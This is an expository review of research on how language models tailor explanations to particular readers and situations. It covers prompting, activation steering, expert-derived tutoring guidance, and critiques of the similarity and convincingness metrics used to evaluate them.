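# Evaluating language-model explanations written for particular readers and situations

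## What makes an explanation fit its reader and situation

A natural-language explanation is written in ordinary sentences, rather than as a formula, a chart or a list of highlighted words. Language models write them to explain facts about the world, such as how antibiotics work, and their own decisions, such as why they recommended a product. Because a model can write a new explanation for each person who asks, researchers have begun to study whether it can tailor the explanation to that person and how to tell whether it has.

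Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, give an example from online shopping. A customer has searched for a bike, the shop recommends a helmet, and the customer asks why. For someone in a hurry, "A helmet makes riding bicycles safer" may be enough. For a careful customer who wants more detail, the paper offers a sentence about California's rules, under which riders below 18 must wear a helmet and older riders should. Zhu and colleagues criticize the short sentence for not helping the careful customer tell one product from another, but the sentence about the law does not help with that either. Still, the better explanation depends on who is asking, because the detail that the careful customer wants is a nuisance to the one in a hurry.

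The explanandum (plural explananda) is the thing to be explained, here the recommendation of a helmet. The audience is the person or group who will read the explanation, along with their knowledge and interests. The situation includes the audience, their circumstances and their purpose in wanting the explanation, so the same customer can be in different situations on a lunch break and on a free Saturday. A situated explanation is adapted to a stated situation, while a generic explanation is written without one.

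### Why quality depends on the reader

People tailor their explanations to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications, mostly on how people explain particular events, and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are called contrastive because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The alternative, called the foil, is often left unstated. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the asker expected her to leave it shut. It is a poor answer if the asker wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so an explainer who has only the words must guess the foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom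 Miller cites, hold that some why-questions have no foil. On their view, people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and these call for an unbroken chain of causes, so the explainer has to know which kind of question is being asked.

People explain an event by picking one or two of its causes, because it has far more than anyone wants to hear. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew a causal chain of over 20 events and 30 causes for a story about a fatal car accident that was only a few paragraphs long. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals were a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere because everybody already knows about the oxygen, even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals, according to Miller, only a likely one. On this view, truth is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

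An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues supports the social part. Participants read a police report about George, a man charged with assault after a school fight. Each then explained the assault to a partner, actually a researcher, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought their partner didn't know about. This is good evidence that people tailor explanations without being told to, but it does not show that the tailoring helped listeners understand.

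The philosopher Peter Achinstein defines explaining as one person's attempt to produce understanding in another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*. A speaker explains a question only if they intend their words to make it understandable by bringing the hearer to know that those words give a correct answer. The person asking also gives tacit instructions. Someone who asks why the power in the house is off wants it back on, so an answer from Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, would be correct but unhelpful. Achinstein also doesn't count "186,000 miles a second" as an explanation of the speed of light, because the number is too large to mean anything by itself. It is better to say that light could circle the earth seven and a half times in a second. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein argues that even the sentence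 "E is a good explanation of q" is pragmatic in a strong sense, where "pragmatic" means dependent on speakers and hearers as well as on the facts.

Carl Hempel, whose 1948 theory started the modern debate, took the opposite view. He defined an explanation by its logical form, as an argument from laws and starting conditions to the event, and thought philosophical analysis could not determine its practical value to anyone. That division is coherent, but evaluating a sentence written for a shopper means testing its practical value. The encyclopedia records a more awkward objection to Achinstein, that his theory cannot distinguish explanations that give the hearer knowledge from those that give only a belief. Grading explanations by asking readers whether they feel satisfied has the same problem.

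### One standard for everyone

Researchers who built the early collections of explanations for machine learning mostly didn't specify who the explanations were for. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 such datasets and began their definitions with a formula that Miller also quotes, in which someone explains something to someone. In these datasets, the "something" is the label on an example. In one example, the first sentence describes a white race dog running on a track and the second describes it running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation reads "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Nothing in the example indicates who needs this explanation or why. The review's tables list each dataset's task, collection method and size, but have no column for the reader.

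Zhu and colleagues read this literature as implicitly assuming a single set of criteria for a good explanation. It should be simple, and it should be clear and informative, for which they cite *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* by Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021). The assumption probably did little harm where explanations served as extra training data for a classifier, one of the main uses that Wiegreffe and Marasović list. It matters more when a person will read the explanation, and recent work still makes it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), twelve participants ranked 120 explanations of fact-checked claims by helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. The paper defines helpfulness as information that helps readers check the claim, which specifies a purpose but not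 who the readers are. Coverage requires all the salient information, which would suit a careful reader but may be too much for a hurried one.

Evaluators can't hold all explanations to one standard by requiring each to name every cause, because there are usually too many. Somebody has to choose among them, and the choice depends on what the reader means to do. *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (Leake, 1991) gives the example of a company that goes bankrupt through bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A politician who wants to prevent the next bankruptcy needs to hear about the taxes, because politicians can change those but not the managers. A shareholder in a low-tax state needs to hear about the managers. An explanation could name both causes, but a real bankruptcy also depends on competitors, demand, past cash reserves, bankruptcy laws and countless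 other things.

### Truth, faithfulness, text quality and fit

Fit is whether an explanation's content, length and wording suit the stated situation. It is easy to confuse with other qualities people mean when they call an explanation good. Truth is whether the text is right about the world. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation of a model's own decision reflects what produced that decision. General text quality covers grammar, clarity and fluency, which a judge can rate without knowing who the reader is.

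An explanation can lack any one of the four properties and still have the other three. Suppose that the shop's system recommends helmets because its sales records show that most bike buyers also buy one, and that the customer is in a hurry. "Most people who buy a bike here also buy a helmet" then has all four properties. If the records are wrong and few bike buyers buy helmets, the same sentence is false, though it still reports what produced the recommendation, reads well and is short. "A helmet makes riding safer" is true, clear and short, but it is unfaithful because safety played no part in the system's choice. "Most peoples who buys bike here buys helmet to" is badly written, but it still gives the customer the true reason quickly. A polished page on how the shop computes which products sell together would be true, faithful and well written, but too long for a customer in a hurry.

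Miller's term for a text like the one about safety is "justification", meaning a text that gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. Both of the helmet answers in Zhu and colleagues' paper may be justifications, because the example leaves open how the shop's system works. Zhu and colleagues want explanations to be both faithful and suitable, and treat suitability as an extension of faithfulness. When several correct paths lead to one decision, the explainer should present the path that suits the audience. But when a decision had a single cause that means nothing to the reader, no wording can make the explanation both fully faithful and fully suitable. Readers' approval cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, so tests of faithfulness examine the model's behaviour.

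Some evaluations score correctness separately from text quality. *Rule2Text* (2025), which studies explanations of rules in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), scores correctness from 1 to 5 regardless of readability, and clarity on a separate scale. It also estimates fluency by how well GPT-2, an early language model, predicts the text, but notes that fluent text may be incorrect.

Philosophers disagree about whether fitting an explanation to its audience can ever justify saying something untrue. *Helping Others to Understand* (Gaszczyk, 2023) starts from a popular video series in which an expert explains one subject at five levels, from a child up to a fellow expert. When speaking to the child, the experts simplify and sometimes say things they believe are false. Achinstein's theory, which requires the hearer to gain knowledge, would make these explanations improper. Gaszczyk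 thinks this requirement is too demanding and proposes instead that an explanation is proper only if it puts the audience in a position to understand the phenomenon, and that this understanding need not be strictly true.

An explanation has to fit the reader's purpose, which may not be the speaker's, so a falsehood isn't acceptable just because it is convenient for the speaker. Leake describes a scene from the film *Breaking Away* in which a used car dies during a test drive and the salesman blames expensive gas, which he says the car hates. This explanation serves the salesman's purpose better than the truth would, but it seems to fail Gaszczyk's norm because it leaves the buyer further from understanding the car, whereas the child has at least begun to understand the subject.

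### What a task has to specify

If the same text can be right for one reader and wrong for another, a fair test must state the situation before anyone writes or grades an explanation. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes software agents that would adapt an explanation as the reader asks questions. The paper is a research plan with no experiments, but it lists what such an agent would need: the explanation to deliver, the target audience, the rhetorical strategy (such as whether to open with the claim or build up to it) and a method for assessing the outcome.

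The explanandum, or what is to be explained, comes first. The example of Elizabeth's door suggests that it should include the foil, the alternative it is contrasted with, where there is one. To illustrate the role of the audience, Liu and colleagues use the example of a journalist explaining a finding that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. General readers would learn that compounds in coffee may improve the body's use of insulin, and what this means for their own coffee drinking. Healthcare professionals would get the size of the effect and its clinical implications, and researchers would get the study method and the biochemistry.

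The reader's purpose needs its own entry, because a description of the reader does not determine it. Leake imagines a company that is about to lay off 20 percent of its workers after promising no layoffs, and lists nine purposes an explanation might serve. One worker wants to find a new job before the next round, and needs to know a warning sign, such as a falling share price. Another is deciding whether to wait for a recall, and needs to know whether the cause is lasting, like foreign competition, or temporary, like overstocking. The same audience description would fit both workers, but each of Leake's sample explanations is sufficient only for its own purpose.

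The remaining essential is the reader's prior knowledge, including mistaken beliefs. Liu and colleagues point out that the memory features of current chatbots may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand. A reader who misunderstands insulin needs a different explanation from one who knows nothing about it. Their list covers the audience's education, values, media habits and disabilities, but oddly omits how much time the reader has, which was the main difference between the two customers in the bike shop.

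### Judging the result

Most studies of fit depend on judgement, which a rating scale turns into a number. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), trained annotators scored explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and for clarity. ChatGPT scored them too, acting as a model judge, a language model that rates or ranks explanations in place of a person. Model judges are cheap but have known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own. Rater agreement is how much more often than chance different judges give the same text the same rating.

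Judges need the specification of the reader and situation as much as the writer does. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,881 questions that leave the asker's needs open, like "Is coffee good for you?", and added invented details about the asker, such as having high blood pressure. People and model judges then chose between two models' answers, with or without those details. With the details, both kinds of judges agreed more and cited style and other surface features less often as their reason. Agreement among people rose from 66–71 percent to 71–76 percent, depending on the pair of models.

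Those percentages make the judges' agreement look stronger than it was. They give the average share of judges who sided with the majority, and three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 percent on that measure. If a tie were a third, equally likely choice, they would still average about 63 percent. Agreement among the human judges may therefore have been little better than chance. Only one of the six increases among them was statistically significant.

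The rankings of the models also changed. Without details about the asker, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash in 49 percent of comparisons and GPT-4o in 40 percent. When both the models and the judges had the details, people preferred GPT-4o by 53 percent to 33. This reversal among human judges came when the models could adapt their answers to the asker. When Malaviya and colleagues gave the details to the judges but not to the models, people still preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the order did not change in any of the three pairs of models. Model judges reversed all three rankings in this condition, perhaps because, as Malaviya and colleagues suggest, they check an answer against each listed detail and so magnify small differences.

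## Getting a model to adapt an explanation

The simplest way to get an adapted explanation is to ask for one in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it writes. A person who wants something brief can name the feature ("in short") or describe the reader ("I am busy") and leave the model to infer what a busy reader needs. Zhu and colleagues tried both on models that are now several generations old. The two versions of their paper use different models and experiments, and only the earlier one includes a study of human readers.

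### Asking in the prompt

The experiments use 1,000 multiple-choice questions that test common sense. The model receives a question and its correct answer, and has to explain why the answer is correct. In one question, a man travels up the mountain every winter because he has a passion for something, and the choices include skiing, knitting and volleyball. The earlier version used OPT 175B, an open model from Meta. When asked to continue the sentence after "because, in short", it wrote "his passion was skiing". After "because, in detail", it wrote that skiing is an activity and that his parents and grandparents did it too. The second text has more detail, but the question doesn't mention his parents or grandparents.

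The later version compares a "busy" situation with a "detailed" one and varies the prompt in three ways. A prompt either names the desired feature or describes the situation. It may also cast the model as an assistant. It either asks for the explanation in a full sentence or stops at "because" and lets the model continue. Zhu and colleagues wrote 68 templates (prompts with blanks for the question and answer) for the eight resulting settings.

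The prompts changed the length of the explanations in all eight settings with GPT-3.5, but in none with Llama2-7B, a much smaller model from Meta. The "detailed" texts were longer than the "busy" ones but, unexpectedly, less concrete. The concreteness score is an average of published ratings for individual words, so words for things people can see and touch raise it, whatever the sentence says. In the earlier version, several prompts asking for brevity and several asking for detail all lowered the score, so it is a poor guide to how detailed an explanation is.

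The earlier version also shows how unreliable prompt wording could be. Of 17 prompts meant for a busy reader, eight made OPT's explanations significantly longer and none made them shorter. One of the eight contained both "I am busy" and "in short". Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra words made the prompts more informative, which led to longer answers. The phrase "in detail" lengthened OPT's explanations, but six ways of saying that the reader cared about details had no significant effect on length. The two phrases that Zhu and colleagues tried on GPT-3 had little effect, and three versions of the much smaller GPT-2 wrote less when asked for detail.

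A model can also meet a request for detail by making things up. In a second task, OPT had to explain why a shop's search had returned a helmet for someone looking for a bike. The prompt said that the customer cared about details, but gave only the search, the product's title and the fact that the two products go together. OPT invented details that such a customer might want, writing that the helmet was the best-selling item in its category, that reviewers had praised it and that it tended to sell out quickly.

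### A score for convincingness

To measure whether an explanation was convincing, Zhu and colleagues used a second model as a tester. They chose RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in missing words. The tester first reads the question and answer, followed by "Is this choice convincing?" and a blank. The researchers take the scores it gives to "yes" and "no" as ways of filling the blank, and convert them into a probability of "yes" between 0 and 1, ignoring all other words. Call this probability y1. They then add the explanation and repeat the test to get y2. The convincingness score is

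C = (y2 − y1 + 1) / 2

If the tester's probability of "yes" is 0.50 without the explanation and 0.64 with it, C is (0.64 − 0.50 + 1) / 2 = 0.57. A score of 0.5 means the explanation made no difference, and a lower score means it reduced the probability of "yes". Because C depends only on the change, an answer with a probability of 0.90 before the explanation cannot score above 0.55, however good the explanation.

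The formula has no term for the reader. The tester gets the same question whether the model wrote the text for a busy person or a careful one, and the length and concreteness scores are calculated the same way for both. A change in these scores shows that the prompt changed the text, but showing that the new text suits a busy reader would require separate evidence that busy readers want what the score measures. Zhu and colleagues' method for choosing prompts assumes that they do. For a busy customer, it picks length as the property that matters, tries every candidate prompt on each question and keeps the shortest result. This is a sensible way to get short explanations, but it would keep a useless explanation over a slightly longer useful one.

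The convincingness score may not even track what convinces people in general. In the earlier version, crowd workers rated 300 of GPT-3's explanations, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.03 with C. For a variant of the score that compares each explanation with the empty phrase "it is what it is", the correlation was 0.09. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero, although Zhu and colleagues think noisy ratings may be part of the reason. Some individual scores also seem wrong. One question asks why it is important to keep a dog's bowl full on hot days. The explanation "it is hot?" scored 0.526, while "they get more dehydrated than humans in the same environment" scored 0.491, which means it counted slightly against the answer.

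### Readers with a time limit

The human study in the earlier version comes closer to testing fit, because it put readers into different situations. Crowd workers in the United States saw two of OPT's explanations of the same answer and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for one) to 5 (strongly for the other). Some were told to try to finish in 20 seconds and had a one-minute limit. Others were told to take their time and had five minutes. Each comparison covered 300 questions with three raters per question, and 463 people took part.

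Hurried readers preferred the "in short" explanation to one written for no particular situation (average rating 3.12). Readers with plenty of time had no significant preference between these two (2.94), and the difference between the two groups' ratings was significant. Readers with time preferred the "in detail" explanation both to the one written for no particular situation (3.19) and to the "in short" one (3.10). Hurried readers showed no preference between "in short" and "in detail" (2.98), though they should have preferred "in short".

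The situation affected what people preferred, but only a little. The hurried readers' preference was 0.12 points, against a standard deviation of 0.71, and the 3.10 result would not remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. It is also unclear what the hurried readers liked, since the "in short" explanations were not significantly shorter than the ones without a situation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the preference came from the meaning of the texts rather than their length. That may be right, but then the prompt helped hurried readers in some way other than shortening the explanations. A crowd worker with a timer also has little reason to care about the answer, unlike a customer who is about to spend money.

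### Prompting newer models

Later work has tried more kinds of prompt and newer models. *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared three families of prompts on a dataset with a human-written explanation for each audience. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked five models for several versions of the same scientific answer, from simple to complex. The models could vary the complexity. Each step up consistently raised the complexity measures among the simpler versions, but among the more complex versions most models' changes went in the right direction only about as often as chance. The results held in a larger sample of 459 and when the prompts used different names for the audiences.

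This is better than Llama2-7B, whose explanations did not change in length at all, but it is a problem for anyone who wants separate explanations for a junior and a senior researcher. Human participants in *Mind the Prompt* (2026) had similar trouble and often could not identify the profile behind a text. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give the model more than a label for its reader. Some fine-tune models (train them further) on texts for particular school grades, and others divide the work among several models. Two methods from 2026 need no further training. One changes the model's internal state, and the other gives it a list of instructions drawn from expert behaviour.

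### Steering a model towards a group

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds to these numbers while the model writes, to push its output in a chosen direction. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) used this method to write explanations for eleven groups, including biologists, pilots, historians and game developers. They had no explanations labelled by reader to train on, so they used explanations written by members of each group. They hypothesized that a group's background and abilities show in how its members write and what they write about.

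Fichtel and colleagues took 500 answers from each of eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people answer each other's questions on a subject. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, described the style and knowledge in each answer and turned the descriptions into short statements, such as "The author includes code snippets." The researchers merged similar statements and dropped those that were too common or too rare, which left 1,250. For each group, such as game developers, they kept the five statements about style and the five about knowledge most strongly associated with its forum. Game developers include code snippets and understand collision detection, which seems reasonable. But the list also has philosophers using tautologies and politicians using sarcasm, though the sarcasm probably comes from people who argue about politics online, few of whom are politicians.

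The next step turns each statement into a direction in the model's activations. The model processes a statement such as "You include code snippets", and then its negation, "You do NOT include code snippets". Subtracting the second set of activations from the first leaves, ideally, only what distinguishes including code from leaving it out. Writing a⁺ and a⁻ for the two sets of activations and w for the weight of each statement, which is larger if the statement is common in the group's answers, the steering vector for a group is

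s = Σ w (a⁺ − a⁻)

where the sum runs over the group's ten statements. When the model then answers a question, the researchers replace its activations a with a + λs in three neighbouring layers. The number λ sets the strength of the push. If it is too low, little changes, and if it is too high, the model produces endless repetition or nonsense. Fichtel and colleagues chose λ and the layers by trying a range of values on 100 practice questions.

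They compared their method with a prompt that names the group and with an earlier steering method by Konen and colleagues. The earlier method averages the activations from whole answers by one group and subtracts the average for all the other groups. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Specificity is the probability that a classifier trained on the forums assigns to the intended group, so guessing among eleven groups would give about 0.09. Factuality is the share of claims that a model judge found supported by Wikipedia. Both come from 97 science questions. The last three columns give average ratings from 1 to 5 by nine experts, three each from biology, philosophy and game development. Each expert rated explanations for their own group on 50 questions.

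| Method | Specificity | Factuality | Tailored to group | Plausible | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the group | 0.128 | 0.322 | 3.12 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
| Same prompt, with Konen and colleagues' steering | 0.694 | 0.126 | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| Prompt with the group and its ten statements, with Fichtel and colleagues' steering | 0.442 | 0.225 | 4.17 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

Naming the group alone gave a specificity barely above guessing. Both steering methods raised specificity a lot but lowered factuality. The classifier's scores favor the new method, because it recognizes groups by the same 1,250 statements the researchers used to build the steering vectors. A bad explanation can also have high specificity. Combining Konen and colleagues' steering with a prompt listing the ten statements brought specificity to 0.803, about the same as for real forum answers, but lowered factuality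 to 0.096.

The experts' ratings are more useful because they separate tailoring from helpfulness. The experts rated the new method's explanations as better tailored, but on average less plausible than the plain prompt's and no more helpful. Helpfulness fell mainly on everyday questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, from 4.04 to 3.39. On science questions, the difference between 4.01 and 3.90 was not significant. Fichtel and colleagues speculate that tailoring helps more with complex subjects, but it didn't raise the helpfulness rating on the science questions either. The experts also disagreed considerably with each other about tailoring, plausibility and helpfulness.

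The explanations of how DNA works show that the steering went wrong by changing what was explained as well as how it was explained. For game developers, the plain prompt produced a standard account of base pairs and proteins, and ended with a sentence about using DNA as an idea in games. Konen and colleagues' steering produced computer code for an object called "DNA" that stores a list of points. The new method compared DNA to a game's code and genes to functions, and advised the reader to comment their code. Fichtel and colleagues present this as successful tailoring, and it does sound like something written for game developers. But it never mentions proteins or base pairs, so a developer who wanted to know how DNA works would learn much more from the plain version.

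This may result from the hypothesis behind the method. Game developers' forum answers contain code because the questions are about programming, which doesn't mean that developers want code in an explanation of biology. Explanations of unfamiliar subjects that game developers found useful would be a better source, but nobody seems to have collected these.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improved tailoring came from steering. The experts compared a prompt that only named the group with a longer prompt that added the ten statements and was combined with steering. They never rated the longer prompt without steering. In the automatic scoring of Qwen2.5-7B, the longer prompt alone raised specificity from 0.128 to 0.224, and adding steering raised it to 0.442. For Llama-3.1-8B, the longer prompt alone reached 0.410, steering added only a little, and the prompt without steering gave the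 best balance of specificity and factuality. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, steering improved both scores over the same prompt, from 0.229 to 0.374 for specificity and from 0.289 to 0.315 for factuality. The loss of accuracy might therefore shrink in larger models, but this is one result, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

### Giving a model the experts' know-how

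A model cannot learn what one reader has misunderstood from a description of a group. Tutors regularly have to respond to an individual student's misunderstanding. In one recorded lesson, a tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has 4 and eats 3, and the student answered 10. A novice tutor called it a good try and awarded a point. An expert who was shown the same conversation suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats. Experts often find it hard to explain how they choose such replies, and this kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge.

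In *Large Language Models Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to try to work out the decisions that experts make before they respond to a student's mistake. They gave it 320 conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade. Each conversation ended with a mistake, followed by a novice's reply and an expert's reply. GPT-4o listed eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with praise. The researchers then put the list into a new prompt, and GPT-4o used it to reply to mistakes it had not seen before. The list is the same for every student, so the model still has to diagnose each mistake itself.

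Cho and colleagues compared these replies with replies written under four other conditions. In the first, GPT-4o had no guidance. In the second, it followed a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. In the third, it followed steps that it had written without reading any conversations. In the fourth, it followed steps drawn from the conversations but limited to three. GPT-4o then acted as the model judge and scored replies to 122 mistakes for usefulness, caring and sounding human, on a scale from 0 to 10. The definition of usefulness favoured replies that lead students to correct themselves over those that give the answer.

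All four kinds of guidance helped. For instance, when a student gave 99 as the value of 6 times 9 + 2, GPT-4o without guidance worked through the whole calculation and gave the answer, 56. With guidance, it asked the student to find 6 times 9 and then add 2. The eight steps from the conversations raised the average score by 0.72 points over no guidance, compared with 0.47 for the framework from the interviews. Replies written with the eight steps also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Cho and colleagues added the rule against giving away answers after the experts had written theirs.

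The individual scores support a narrower claim than the title's, which is that models explain experts better than experts do. Compared with the interview framework, the eight steps raised scores for caring by 0.45 points, sounding human by 0.12 and usefulness by 0.17, though the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Two of the eight steps are instructions to encourage the student, whereas the framework lists encouragement as one option among many. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from telling the tutor to be nice, which is something experts can put into words themselves.

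Another comparison is more favorable to the method. Cho and colleagues replaced the eight steps with two sets of tutoring tips that would apply to any subject. The overall scores were about the same, and one set of tips scored higher than the eight steps on caring. But the eight steps scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 points over one set and 0.60 over the other. The guidance from the conversations therefore seems to include something about how to respond to mistakes in mathematics, in addition to kindness.

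It is less clear that the model needed the experts' conversations to find it. With GPT-4o, steps written after reading the conversations scored 0.28 points higher than steps written without them. When Cho and colleagues repeated the procedure with two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance still improved the replies, and the steps from the conversations still beat the interview framework. But steps written with and without the conversations no longer differed significantly. Perhaps the transcripts contained little about tutoring that the newer models had not already learned. None of the guidance that the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku wrote for itself improved its replies.

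To check the scores given by models, Cho and colleagues had eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics rate a sample of replies. The rank correlation between human and model ratings was 0.71 for overall quality but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters most to whether an explanation fits the student's mistake.

The researchers also gave the guidance to human beginners. In an online experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each replied to five mistakes. Four of the five groups first read one of the sets of guidance, with three worked examples. GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and caring and compared them with experts' replies to the same mistakes. Beginners without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview framework scored 0.43 below, and those with the eight steps scored 0.09 above. The last estimate is too uncertain to show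 that the beginners matched the experts.

Here too, the eight steps scored significantly higher than the interview framework on caring but not on usefulness. About 60 percent of the replies from beginners who had read the eight steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 percent from those who had read the steps written without conversations. No student read any of the new replies, so the study did not test whether they would help a child who thought Mike had 10 cookies left get the next problem right.

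## Comparing explanations with ones written for each audience

Evaluators can check an adapted explanation without recruiting readers by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same audience. *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, by Pengshuo Qiu, Frank Rudzicz and Zining Zhu, introduced a dataset for this purpose called Situation-Based Explanation. The earlier experiment with "busy" and "detailed" prompts had no human-written explanations for comparison.

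The dataset contains 100 explananda (things to be explained) on subjects such as food, gaming, business and the news. For each one, the researchers chose three audiences and gave each audience a "desired feature", which is something that audience is supposed to care about. They wrote one reference explanation for each of the 300 pairs of explanandum and audience.

One of the claims to be explained is that educational technology can be meaningful. Students want engaging tools that suit their preferences, so the reference explanation written for them is about personalized and enjoyable learning. Teachers want to save time, so theirs is about automating tasks. Parents want to help their children study, so theirs is about resources for doing that. Giving each audience a different reason to like educational technology is a kind of adaptation, but it isn't the same as explaining one thing to a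 child and then to a physician.

### Turning similarity into a score

A sentence embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Qiu and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, popular embedding model. Foland (2025) tested the same model in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* and found that unrelated paragraphs usually score near 0 and paraphrases above 0.9.

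The dataset's first score, called the similarity score, is the cosine similarity between a model's explanation and the reference for the intended audience. An explanation can do well on it without any adaptation, because all three references are about educational technology. The second score, called the matching score, therefore takes all three references into account. If s₁ is the similarity to the right reference, and s₂ and s₃ are the similarities to the other two, then

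p = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

matching score = −ln p

Here p works like the probability of picking the right reference. The matching score falls as p rises, so a lower score is better. If all three similarities are equal, p is 1/3 and the score is ln 3, or about 1.099. Suppose instead that a text for students has a similarity of 0.63 to the students' reference and 0.51 to each of the other two. Then p is 1.878 / (1.878 + 1.665 + 1.665), or 0.361, and the score is 1.020.

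A model's average matching score can be better than 1.099 only if the model gives different audiences different texts. If all three get the same text, any probability that text gains for one audience comes from the other two. As expected, the prompt that named no audience scored about 1.10 with every model.

But the scale is badly compressed. Even a similarity of 1 to the right reference and 0 to the others gives a score of 0.551. An explanation of educational technology is unlikely to reach that score, because it would have to be unrelated to two other texts on the same subject. If the three references had similarities of 0.6 to each other, an exact copy of the right one would score 0.850. Qiu and colleagues don't report what the references themselves would score, so it is hard to know how good a score of 1.02 is.

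The compression occurs because the formula's inputs are cosines, which cannot exceed 1. The specificity score that Fichtel and colleagues used avoids this because their classifier's raw outputs have no such limit, so it could reach 0.80 with eleven groups to choose from. Here, p can't exceed 0.58 unless some of the similarities are negative.

### What the prompts changed

Qiu and colleagues tried 16 prompts on seven models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini Pro and four open models, including two versions of Llama 2. The table gives average results for the main comparisons. The last column converts each matching score back into p, which would be 0.333 with guessing.

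| What the prompt contained | Similarity | Matching score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 0.599 | 1.046 | 0.351 |
| Desired feature | 0.602 | 1.040 | 0.353 |
| Audience and desired feature | 0.634 | 1.021 | 0.360 |
| Audience, desired feature and worked examples | 0.766 | 1.031 | 0.357 |

Prompts that named both the audience and the desired feature had the best matching score, and Qiu and colleagues recommend them. The improvement is small. If the two wrong references are equally similar to the text, a score of 1.046 means the right one is more similar by about 0.08, and 1.021 means it is more similar by about 0.12. Qiu and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. They also describe a difference of 0.014 between two ways of ending the prompt as not substantial, although adding the audience to prompts that named the desired feature improved the score by only 0.019.

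Some of the improvement may come from models repeating the prompt's wording. The researchers wrote each reference to address the desired feature, and this prompt includes that feature. For the students, it asked for an explanation about "engaging and adaptive learning tools tailored to individual preferences". GPT-4's answer opened with that phrase, and Gemini Pro used it as a heading. Repeating the phrase would probably bring any text closer to the students' reference, even if the rest of the text didn't help a student. The researchers could have checked this by scoring the phrase alone as an explanation.

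The worked examples raised the similarity score a lot, from 0.634 to 0.766, but made the matching score slightly worse. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models learn the template of the examples but don't get better at understanding the situation. A simpler explanation is that the examples in the prompt for students were the reference explanations for teachers and parents, which the matching score penalises an answer for resembling. A model that imitates them will move towards all three references, because the same people wrote all three in the same style. A rough calculation from the averages fits this explanation, since similarity to the right reference rose by about 0.13 and similarity to the wrong ones by about 0.15. Examples from a different explanandum, such as one about food, would have been a fairer test.

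The researchers also asked models to write the prompts. According to the abstract, these prompts led to explanations more precisely aligned with the situation. In the results section, however, the prompts rank below the plain template that names the audience and the desired feature. Both statements could be true if the abstract's comparison is with a weaker prompt, but the abstract doesn't name one, and the results section is more specific. There, the researchers attribute the lower ranking to requirements that the models added, such as an instruction to discuss the consequences of a problem. A text that follows such an instruction will differ from a reference that doesn't mention consequences, even if some readers would have liked to read about them.

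Adding a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant lowered the similarity score from 0.635 to 0.590 and barely changed the matching score (1.038 to 1.034). Qiu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the sentence is unnecessary.

### Long answers and short references

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro scored worse than GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low scores to explanations that were too long and too specific. The reference explanations averaged 29.5 words, while GPT-3.5's averaged 137.6, Gemini Pro's 198.7 and GPT-4's 421.9, about 14 times the reference length.

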